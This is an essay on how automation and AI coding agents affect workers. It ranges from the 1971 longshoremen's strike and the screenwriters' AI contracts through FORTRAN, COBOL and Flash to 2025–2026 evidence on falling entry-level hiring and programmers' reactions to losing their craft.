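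Containers then changed the work much more than the 1960 agreement had assumed, and in 1971 the longshoremen began a strike that lasted more than 130 days. The settlement included a new income guarantee, this time with a smaller guarantee for B men. The union has fewer members on the docks than in 1960 but still bargains for all the main West Coast ports. Unlike the printers' union, it kept control of hiring, and its members run the cranes that replaced much of their manual work. A port also can't easily send its ships elsewhere during a strike, whereas the newspapers had found other people to do the typing.

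### Screenwriters and AI

Hollywood's screenwriters have negotiated one of the most detailed contracts on AI so far. John August (2023), a screenwriter on the negotiating committee of their union, the Writers Guild of America, explained in *My history with AI* that the union had two main demands when talks began in 2023. It wanted to prevent AI from writing or rewriting scripts under the contract, and to keep writers' own work from being used to generate new versions. The writers struck for nearly five months, and 99 per cent of those who voted approved the resulting contract (Michigan Public, 2023).

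The writers won most of their first demand. Under the contract, text produced by AI does not count as a writer's work, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the union's eastern branch (WGAE). If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires someone to fix it, it can't pay that person the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats them as the first writer. Studios must also disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.

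Like the printers' policy of 1889, these rules allow the machine but remove much of the saving from using it to replace a member. On the second demand, the 2023 contract only left the union free to argue that training AI on scripts was illegal.

The writers have since renewed the contract without a strike. Members approved it in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026), and it runs until 1 May 2030. According to the WGA summary of the terms, all the 2023 protections remain. The main addition requires a company to notify the union if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and payment for the writers, but it has no right to refuse the licence.

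The AI terms govern how studios treat the writers they hire, including the fee for a rewrite, but not how many they hire. They therefore don't help someone who never gets a first writing job. In its summary, the union says that a shrinking industry has reduced the number of jobs, though it doesn't blame AI. Much of the 2026 negotiation went into rescuing the writers' health fund, because more people were relying on it between jobs and fewer were earning contributions to it. The miners' fund had a similar problem in the late 1950s.

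### A fund paid for by AI companies

Most workers who might lose a job to AI have no union to bargain for them, so some politicians want to provide the compensation by law. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), it would put new taxes on the largest technology companies' digital advertising revenue, AI usage and "excess profits". The money would go into a fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. The fund would support small businesses and paid routes into jobs that depend on human judgement or physical presence. The bill would also raise unemployment benefit to at least 75 per cent of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks.

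In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers praise his bill. Support in Congress looks much weaker. The bill had no co-sponsors the day after Kelly introduced it, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a rival plan in June that would require large AI companies to hand over half their shares to a public fund. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another, a tax on AI use that would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care.

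Like the coal royalty and the sixpence a yard before it, Kelly's usage tax would keep raising money as the number of workers fell. It also shares their weakness, because the fund would run short if AI companies did badly. His excess-profits tax would be especially unreliable, because a company can displace many workers before it makes any profit.

The benefit would be generous by American standards but small compared with what displaced workers usually lose. Twenty-six weeks at 75 per cent is about four and a half months' pay. Davis and von Wachter found that men who lost jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings even when unemployment was low. Unemployment benefit goes mainly to people who have lost a job, so a graduate who can't find a first one would normally get nothing from that part of the bill. The paid routes into other work might help, but only if the fund creates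 enough places.

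## Earlier attempts to automate programming

Few programmers have ever belonged to a union like the printers' or the longshoremen's, and for most of the occupation's history they hardly needed one. Since the 1950s, computer makers and managers have announced several times that new software would do much of a programmer's work, but the number of people writing software kept rising. Many people expect coding agents to increase it too, and whether they are right depends on why it rose before.

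### Coding by hand

Computers around 1950 followed only instructions written in their own numerical codes. Each instruction did something small, such as adding the number in one memory cell to a running total. Programmers broke a problem into hundreds or thousands of these steps and chose a memory cell for every number.

They also had to work around the machine's limits. John Backus, a programmer at IBM, remembered this as great fun. *Programming in America in the 1950s* (Backus, 1976) describes an IBM machine that could store only 150 numbers and read its instructions from loops of paper tape. One long calculation kept going wrong at regular intervals, and for a long time nobody could see why. Someone had twisted a loop when gluing its ends together, so the machine read each number backwards on every second turn.

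Employers had expected programming to be much simpler. The main textbooks of the late 1940s divided the job between a planner, who worked out the method, and a coder, who merely wrote it down for the machine. Ensmenger (2003), in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, traces this division to the way the army had organised its human computers. The division soon broke down because coders kept having to go back to the mathematics to make a program work. During the 1950s most companies stopped distinguishing between the two jobs.

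"Automatic programming" was the usual name for software that took over part of this work. Backus explains in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that in 1954 it often meant only letting programmers write short names instead of numerical codes, or fetching ready-made routines from a library. The most popular systems made the computer imitate another one that was easier to program, but this made programs run five or ten times more slowly.

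### One line of FORTRAN

Backus proposed a more ambitious system in late 1953, mainly to save money. The programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took a quarter to half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the total cost.

His team's answer was FORTRAN, a language close to ordinary algebra, with a compiler, which is a program that translates such a language into machine instructions. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, give this line as an example:

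`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

It finds one solution of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. One asterisk means "multiply", two mean "to the power of", and SQRTF takes a square root. If A is 2, B is 10 and C is 8, the computer has to do roughly this:

1. Fetch B, divide it by 2 and store the result, 5.
2. Fetch the 5, multiply it by itself and store 25.
3. Fetch A, multiply it by C and store 16.
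4. Fetch the 25 and subtract 16, which leaves 9.
5. Jump to a library routine that finds the square root, 3.
6. Subtract the 5 from step 1, which leaves −2.
7. Divide by A and store the answer, −1, as ROOT.

That is about fifteen machine instructions, not counting those in the square-root routine. A programmer working by hand wrote all of them and kept track of where each number was stored. The compiler also produced fairly economical code. For instance, it computed B/2 only once, although the formula uses that value twice.

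The team reported that one programmer, after a day's course and some time with the manual, wrote a 47-statement FORTRAN program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions, which he estimated might have taken three days to code by hand. The team picked this example itself and admitted that such cases seldom give a good measure of a system's usefulness.

Somewhat better evidence came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs for customers and kept careful records. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reports that FORTRAN cut the company's average cost per working instruction to about a quarter of what it had been. The compiler's designers had written in 1954 that it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", but the first version was rather poor at helping people find their mistakes.

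### The "priesthood"

Backus recalled that many programmers of the 1950s saw themselves as a priesthood, "guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They welcomed help with clerical drudgery but ridiculed the idea that a machine could write an efficient program. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had the first compiler for algebra running at MIT by January 1954, but hardly anyone wrote about it.

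Backus had spent years trying to persuade these people, so he was not a neutral witness. He also admits in the same paper that he had long misremembered FORTRAN's origins, until he saw a letter he had written in 1954. But there is also evidence from the time. Two programmers reported in 1954 that many of their colleagues "strongly opposed" even the use of ordinary decimal numbers, because they thought instructing the machine should be left to the initiated.

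The sceptics also had good technical reasons for doubt. Laning and Zierler's compiler made programs run about ten times more slowly, and other inventors had oversold clumsy systems. The resistance faded quickly once FORTRAN produced fast programs. FORTRAN went out to users in April 1957, and a year later more than half of the 26 computer centres surveyed were using it for most of their problems. The Yorkshire croppers had fought the shearing frame because it threatened their living, whereas a programmer who lost an argument about FORTRAN could easily find another job.

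FORTRAN's designers wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and many did. Backers of the new languages had hoped to eliminate the need for skilled programmers, but Ensmenger finds that the languages raised programmers' status. Because programmers spent less time on machine code, they did more analysis and design. In 1965, the computer expert Willis Ware estimated that defining and analysing the problem took at least half of the hours in a programming project, and no improvement in languages would shorten that part.

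### COBOL and the shortage of programmers

COBOL, which appeared in 1960, did for business what FORTRAN had done for science. A line might read `SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY`. Its sponsors hoped managers would be able to read the programs their companies ran on. A review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) describes a broader hope that scientists and business people would write programs themselves and no longer need the "computer boys".

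Managers could read a line like that one, but a payroll program has thousands of lines, and a manager could understand each of them without knowing what the program would do when someone changed jobs mid-month. Specialists still wrote the programs, though more people could now become specialists. According to Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, companies could train ordinary employees in COBOL within a few months. In a 1965 briefing, the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled programmer could still beat the compiler, but asked how many such people the average office needed.

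Taylor had made much the same case for replacing machinists with cheaper men, but programmers did not become cheap. By 1967 the United States had about 100,000 of them, and the industry said it needed another 50,000 at once. *Fortune* thought programming was probably the country's best-paid technological occupation. Ensmenger and Aspray report in *Software as Labor Process* that some New York firms sent programming work to inmates of Sing Sing. The figures are estimates from an industry complaining about a shortage, so they may be high, but nobody at the time described a surplus of experienced programmers.

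### Kraft's prediction

Managers disliked depending on programmers who were hard to replace. Large programs were often late and over budget, and IBM's OS/360 operating system cost more than half a billion dollars, four times what the company had planned. At a NATO conference in 1968, the programmer Douglas McIlroy proposed making software from mass-produced components. Others promoted structured programming, in which programmers build everything from a few standard patterns. This made programs easier to understand and to divide among several people.

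The sociologist Philip Kraft saw this as another case of the deskilling Braverman had described. In *Programmers and Managers* (1977) he argued that employers were simplifying and standardising programming so that machines could eventually do it. A few experts would advise managers, and everyone else would carry out assigned work. Numerical control had recently moved decisions from machinists to programmers, and on Kraft's account programmers were now being deskilled too.

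Kraft was right that many managers wanted a method that would free them from relying on the craft knowledge of individual programmers, and Ensmenger also thinks they kept looking for one. But they don't seem to have found it. In 1994, critics were still complaining that artisans wrote most software by hand, using techniques they could neither measure nor repeat reliably.

### Programming without programmers

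The next attempt came in the early 1980s with "fourth-generation" languages. The user describes the result, and the software works out the steps. With a line or two, a sales manager could list every customer in Ohio who owed more than $1,000, largest debts first, a report that might take several pages of COBOL. Program generators wrote a program from the user's answers to a series of questions. A British one from 1981 was called The Last One because it was supposed to be the last program anyone would need to write.

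The best-known forecast was *Application Development Without Programmers*, by the consultant James Martin. He thought computers were multiplying so much faster than programmers that users would have to do a lot of the work themselves, but he did not expect mass unemployment. Users did take on a lot of the work, especially with spreadsheets, and employers kept hiring programmers.

| Year | People employed in the United States | Source |
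|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 2,000–4,000 in computing jobs | Speakers at a training conference |
| 1967 | 100,000 programmers | Industry estimate |
| 1983 | 443,000 programmers; 276,000 systems analysts and computer scientists | Official household survey |
| 2000 | About 700,000 programmers; 1.8 million systems analysts and computer scientists | Official household survey |

The figures in the early rows are rough, and the categories changed. Still, the two official rows show that jobs centred on analysis grew much faster than programming in the narrow sense, which shrank after 2000. The government's survey of employers counted about 530,000 computer programmers in 2000 and fewer than 150,000 in 2022. In 2022 it also counted about 1.5 million software developers.

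Some of the decline in programmer jobs came from changes in job titles, and some came from programming moving abroad. But the official definition of a programmer is, roughly, someone who writes code to a design supplied by a developer or engineer. Kraft had expected this to become the normal job, but it declined instead.

### What happened to Flash programmers

Sometimes a single programming skill loses its value while the occupation grows. Flash, Adobe's software for putting games, advertisements and animations on web pages, took months or years to learn well. In April 2010 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, announced that its phones and tablets would not support Flash. By 2015, the number of Flash jobs on one large freelancing website had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

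In *The Death of a Technical Skill*, Horton and Tambe (2020) used the site's records to match 1,397 freelancers who had worked with Flash to 1,342 who had not, but who had similar earnings, hours and time on the site. They then compared how the two groups' work changed after the announcement, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities with and without dial telephones.

On average, the Flash group's hourly pay did not fall, but its members worked about 10 per cent fewer hours than the comparison group. The estimated reduction was 20 per cent for someone who had worked only in Flash, though both figures are imprecise. Pay held up because people left Flash about as fast as the jobs disappeared, so each remaining job attracted as many applicants as before. Departures peaked about five months after the announcement, when there was still plenty of Flash work. Many newcomers never learned Flash.

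Horton and Tambe explain this by what a job teaches as well as what it pays. Once Flash had no future, a 25-year-old who took a Flash project gave up the chance to get better at something that did, so the same hourly rate was a worse deal. Someone near retirement had less reason to care. Older freelancers did in fact lose both pay and hours, while younger ones' pay rose slightly. In the 2025 version of the study, Horton and Tambe suggest that employers with old systems to maintain might do well to hire older workers.

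The result is less reassuring than it may sound. Half of the Flash freelancers had spent no more than about 13 per cent of their hours on Flash, so for many of them it was a sideline. They could also move to newer tools such as HTML5, which replaced Flash while demand for web games and animations continued. Horton and Tambe's explanation assumes that the market for other skills is large enough to absorb people leaving Flash without lowering pay. If coding agents reduce the value of many programming skills at once, programmers who switch from one skill to another may find that the new one has lost value too.

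### Do coding agents work like compilers?

Haldar thinks the debate about AI and programming is "of exactly the same shape" as the one about compilers. In *The End of Programming as We Know It*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly similarly argues that compilers, operating systems and website builders each made some skills unnecessary, but that each time cheaper software led to more programmers. He expects AI to do the same.

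For this to happen, demand for software has to grow faster than the work needed for each program falls. FORTRAN's own figures show how much growth that can take. If programming was three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem by computer, and FORTRAN cut that part to a quarter of its previous level, the total cost fell by about 56 per cent. But each problem now needed only a quarter of the programming, so there had to be four times as many problems to keep the same number of programmers employed. For the lower cost alone to produce that increase, the demand elasticity would have to be about 1.7.

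Demand grew far more than fourfold, but compilers don't account for all of the growth. Computers also became much cheaper and more powerful over the same years. According to Ensmenger, memory and speed each improved about tenfold in the first half of the 1960s alone. Some of the new programming jobs would have existed without FORTRAN or COBOL. Perhaps there would have been even more jobs, since each program would have taken longer to write.

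O'Reilly supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive and that the opportunities for software grow twentyfold, which would require twice as many programmers. The arithmetic is correct, but he assumes the twentyfold growth. If opportunities grew only fivefold, half as many programmers as now would be enough.

The argument also depends on people remaining better than the machine at some necessary part of the work. So far they always have, which supports O'Reilly, and that part has usually been larger than outsiders expected. If Ware's estimate still held and agents did only the coding, a programmer's output could at most double, and demand for software has doubled many times before. Someone also has to find out what a business needs, and its own staff may not know until they see a program that does the wrong thing.

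A compiler only translated a complete procedure that a person had already devised, and if the procedure was wrong, so was the translation. A coding agent can start from a loose request, choose the procedure, test the result and correct it. Programmers moved into these tasks when compilers took over the coding. Backus partly anticipated this change in 1958, when he predicted that progress in the "mechanization of thought processes" would let people ask for programs ever more easily and briefly.

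A programmer who only passes requests to an agent may also be easy to replace. In *The Last Solo Programmers*, published in Communications of the ACM, Carlos Baquero warns that people who supervise AI without learning to program may add very little of their own. He thinks programming could disappear as a skill if new programmers depend too much on such tools, and he compares it to operating the comptometer, a mechanical adding machine. More than 20,000 people a year graduated from comptometer schools in the 1920s, but the skill has since vanished, even though the world does far more arithmetic now.

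The history of compilers is therefore good evidence that people keep finding uses for cheaper software, but very weak evidence that they will need programmers to make it, because earlier tools could do much less of the rest of the job than current ones can. In 1960 a compositor could have made the same argument, citing some sixty years of experience with the Linotype to show that typesetting machines were good for compositors. Within about twenty years, computers had taken over the typesetting at most large newspapers.

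## Programmers and other knowledge workers since 2022

Experienced programmers in the United States have mostly kept their jobs since coding agents arrived. The clearest change in the employment records is that fewer people in their early twenties are entering occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### What coding agents can do

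METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three days' work for a person, on a new and harder set of tasks. The figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually did at least as well as the skilled people it tested.

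The 27 hours is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. A model with this horizon fails about half the tasks of that length, so someone has to check which ones it got wrong.

The exact horizon depends on how accurately METR timed the people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those timings to METR's analysis. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Even if the true horizon were 12 hours, models would reach 27 hours in four or five months at the current rate.

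A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. METR also tested models on work that needs more judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A programmer's job includes both kinds of work. Checking whether a payroll program adds up correctly is easy, but checking whether it is the program the company needed is much harder.

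A small experiment suggests how much difference a better model makes to the person using it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, released only that February. Everyone had an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. This is also the kind of task that suits the models best, because a program's speed is easy to measure.

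### From writing code to supervising it

Paul Taylor, a university professor, described using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the London Review of Books in spring 2026. It has no buttons or menus, and the user types instructions in English. A typical change to an existing program now goes roughly like this:

1. The programmer describes the change and any limits on it, such as which files the agent must leave alone.
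2. The agent reads the relevant code, looks up what it doesn't know and chooses an approach.
3. It edits the files and writes tests for the new code.
4. It runs the tests, reads the error messages and corrects its own mistakes, often several times.
5. The programmer tries the result, reads some or all of the code, and accepts it or sends it back.

Programmers used to do the middle three steps themselves, which took up much of the day. Taylor asked for a version of a 1972 *Star Trek* game he had played as a child, and got 861 lines of code that ran immediately. A racing game took seven or eight rounds of corrections and was still "a little ropey". He thought he would have given better instructions if he had known more about computer graphics, so expertise still helped, at least with the first step.

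Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, announced in 2026 that its next version would no longer have an editing window at the centre of the screen. Programmers would mainly use it to oversee agents. When Taylor worked this way, he spent most of his time wondering whether he was thinking about the problem in the right way and what to ask for next. He found this tiring but hardly passive, so he doesn't think the programmer is quite like an airline pilot watching an autopilot.

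The most detailed figures on this kind of work come from Anthropic, which sells the tools and has an interest in showing that they work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Three agents running for an hour count as three hours, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much they got done.

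*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers were submitting 5.1 times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters' output rose considerably after adoption. The company deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and the keenest may have been about to speed up anyway. The number of changes is also a rough measure of output because an agent may split the same work into smaller pieces.

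Checking has become the slow part of working with AI agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Managing agents grew from 10 to 22 per cent of the work. Non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to summarise and monitor it.

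Some of those non-technical staff now make their own software. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, describes a salesman who took three or four hours to build a data dashboard he needed, which would previously have been far beyond his ability. James Martin predicted much the same in *Application Development Without Programmers* some forty years earlier.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

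The best-known evidence on jobs comes from three economists at Stanford University, who used monthly payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for American employers. The records cover millions of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, ranked occupations by how exposed they were to AI, with software development and customer service near the top. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. They have published three main versions of the result:

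| Published | Gap for ages 22–25 | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 13% | Allowing for changes that affected a whole firm |
| November 2025 | 16% | Allowing for changes that affected a whole firm |
| August 2026 | 19% | Direct comparison with young workers in less exposed occupations |

The figures do not form a single series because the method changed. In a direct comparison, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a gap of 15 per cent for July 2025 and 19 per cent for June 2026. The gap therefore widened, but by less than the table suggests.

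The latest figure, 19 per cent, is the gap that opened between young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations and in the others. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the more exposed occupations at the end and 110 in the others, and 89 is 19 per cent below 110. Close to half of the gap is therefore growth that young people in exposed occupations missed out on, not jobs that disappeared.

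Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and base pay hardly changed. The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at knowledge people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while experienced workers also know things they learned on the job. By contrast, when telephone exchanges were automated, the women already at the switchboard lost most, and those who came later generally found other work.

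Anthropic's own hiring shows a similar shift. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, another Chinese summary of the company's study, reports that junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of new technical hires between early 2025 and 2026, and from 21 to 14 per cent of all technical staff. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Still, the company had tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of junior people doubled, from 21 in a staff of 100, for example, to 42 in a staff of 300. Few employers are growing that fast, and at a company of constant size the same change in hiring would leave far fewer junior jobs.

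A wider measure comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). By its estimate, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued along its 2005–19 path. The researchers say that most of the missing workers were never hired. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the 1.5 million shortfall is therefore growth that did not happen, and the size of the shortfall depends on how far one trusts the pre-pandemic trend.

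Both reports raise the question of where experienced workers will come from. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) points out that people used to learn what a good report looked like by proofreading other people's, and that a chatbot now does the proofreading. An employer that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately but may not notice a shortage of experienced staff for years.

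### Studies that find little effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on the earnings or hours of people who already had jobs. The study surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with those whose employers didn't. The result held in every occupation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

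The Danish study has an advantage over the Stanford research because it measures who used AI, while the Stanford data record workers' occupations but not whether they used it. But the Danish data end before coding agents became widespread, and a study that mainly follows people in work can easily miss a fall in hiring. The Danish result agrees quite well with the Stanford finding for experienced workers.

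*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with it. Fairlie and Wu used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate was no higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

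Both results could be correct. A graduate who can't find a programming job may take a job in a shop or go back to university, and wouldn't count as unemployed in either case. A household survey also contains relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a small increase in their unemployment.

Layoff counts give another reason to doubt that AI has displaced many incumbents. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math". That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because many companies may use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway, as Dash (2026) suspects in *What do coders do after AI?*. It could also be too low, because other companies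 may replace people with software without saying so. Layoff counts also leave out people who were never hired.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

Software companies faced several other changes at about the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Between March 2022 and July 2023, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to more than 5 per cent. This hit technology companies hard, because investors had been funding them to grow first and make profits later. Many had also hired heavily in 2021, when people were doing much more online. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 made companies deduct the cost of software development over several years instead of all at once. In 2025, Congress reversed this for work done in the United States.

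The decline's early start favours these explanations. ADP Research found that by January 2024 the United States already employed fewer software developers than six years earlier, and coding agents can't have caused that. On SWE-Bench, a widely used set of real programming problems, AI systems solved 4.4 per cent in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024, according to the November 2025 version of the Stanford paper. Few employers could have been replacing programmers with AI in 2023, though some may have stopped hiring because they expected it to improve.

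Interest rates are harder to blame for what has happened since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. The hiring boom doesn't explain it either, because young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, and they have fallen further behind since. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring was worst.

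They acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely. With improved data, the estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the exact method. They therefore call the results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

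Outsourcing is the hardest explanation to rule out. Work that a company can describe clearly and check easily suits an AI model, but it can also go to a cheaper programmer in another country, and American payroll records would look the same either way. The gap remained when the Stanford researchers accounted for whether a job could be done remotely, a reasonable stand-in for whether someone abroad could do it. But Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work, which is what outsourcing would produce.

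Recent evidence from advertisements for software jobs is mixed. Taylor quotes figures showing that permanent jobs in the United Kingdom that mentioned "software engineering" fell by nearly half, from 10,858 in the six months to April 2024 to 5,698 in the same period two years later. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that software listings in the United States have risen by 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related jobs, while young developers' employment is down by 20 per cent.

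In the United States, higher interest rates and over-hiring seem to have started the slump in software hiring, and AI seems to have since kept beginners from sharing in the recovery. If interest rates were still holding back hiring in general, senior jobs should be affected too. This explanation is an inference from timing, and the effects of the next recession or rise in outsourcing could easily be mistaken for further effects of AI.

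### What programmers say about it

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, an experienced programmer, published *We mourn our craft*, an essay in which many others recognised themselves. He thinks AI tools write better code than he does, or soon will. He expects to miss shaping code like clay, chasing a strange bug until two in the morning, and putting his name to something he made. He compares his new role to that of an airport security officer, checking that nothing dangerous gets through. He expects most programmers with a mortgage to adopt the tools anyway, because younger colleagues who use them will produce so much more.

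Taylor's sense of loss is quieter. He remembers being so absorbed in a program that he lost track of time and couldn't respond right away to what was around him, and says very little absorbs him like that now. He considers programming a craft, like carpentry. He hasn't written code for more than eighteen months and doubts he ever will again, though he admits that coding was never a large part of his job.

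Other programmers feel they have lost little. Les Orchard, another long-standing programmer, learned BASIC at seven because he wanted to make things happen on a screen. He distinguishes craft-lovers from "make-it-go people" like himself. The two groups used to do the same work, so nobody could tell them apart until the agents arrived. Orchard still finds a puzzle in the work, now at a higher level. He does grieve for the world around the work, but not for the typing.

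People in the same job can differ over which part of it is drudgery. Anil Dash, a technologist and writer who has coded since childhood, argues that AI takes the human part out of writing or photography and leaves the drudgery, whereas in programming it takes the drudgery. Lawson, who enjoyed writing code and now has to check it, would presumably say that AI has left him with the drudgery, as Dash says it does to writers.

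However, Dash expects the many people who took up programming as a steady, well-paid job to suffer most, because agents can produce the standard business software they write and their employers will not hesitate to lay them off. He thinks programmers who love the work may keep their jobs but hardly recognise them. He acknowledges "a real grief" for people who cared about elegant code.

### Hong Minhee on alienation

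In *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft*, Hong Minhee, who maintains open-source software (code that anyone may use and change), uses Karl Marx's ideas to explain the split between Lawson and Orchard. Marx thought that wage labour could separate people from four things: what they make, the act of making it, other people, and their own human capacities. Hong considers separation from the act of making the most important here. People can imagine something before they make it and then work to bring it about, which Marx thought was close to what makes them human. Lawson valued that process, most of which agents now do, whereas Orchard valued the result, which he now gets sooner.

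Hong then argues that employers are pushing programmers to stop writing code by hand. Nobody forbids it, but an employer who compares them with colleagues using agents will penalise them for being slow. Marx wrote that workers needed time to learn the difference between machinery and the way its owners used it, and Hong thinks grieving programmers should make the same distinction. Hong, who lives on grants and has no manager counting output, writes the interesting code by hand, gives the repetitive parts to a model, and feels none of Lawson's distress.

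This is only one case, but it is useful because the tools are the same and only the conditions differ. Hong also concedes that the problem would remain after capitalism, since any community would have to decide what to do about people who work more slowly than a machine.

Hong's use of Marx is less convincing in one place. Hong follows a common distinction between objective alienation, which exists whether or not a worker feels it, and subjective alienation, which is the feeling, and says that Orchard escapes alienation because he was never attached to the act of coding. But if objective alienation doesn't depend on feelings, an employed Orchard is as alienated as an employed Lawson and just minds it less. Hong seems to have found a difference in temperament, with economic pressure determining how much alienation hurts.

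Braverman's separation of conception from execution also fits agents awkwardly. A programmer who uses an agent still does much of the thinking, or at least decides what to ask for, but no longer carries it out. Lawson's essay suggests that for some people the two were never really separate, because they worked out what they thought by writing the code.

One reply to Lawson illustrates another of Marx's four separations, the separation from other people. The reader who wrote it had once contributed two small changes to Pinafore, a social media program that Lawson used to maintain, and remembered that he took the time to review and correct them and credited the reader in the release notes. The reader could perhaps now get an AI model to build something like Pinafore, but then the two would never have met.

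### How common these feelings are

Essays like these describe a feeling but don't measure how many people share it. People who write about programming in their spare time are more likely than most to love it, and readers who felt nothing had little reason to reply to Lawson. Even those who replied disagreed with one another. One, aged 23, hated AI in programming and objected to the idea that only older people did, while another thought there had never been a better time to build things. Several insisted that AI could not yet match their own code, though METR's November results make that claim harder to defend.

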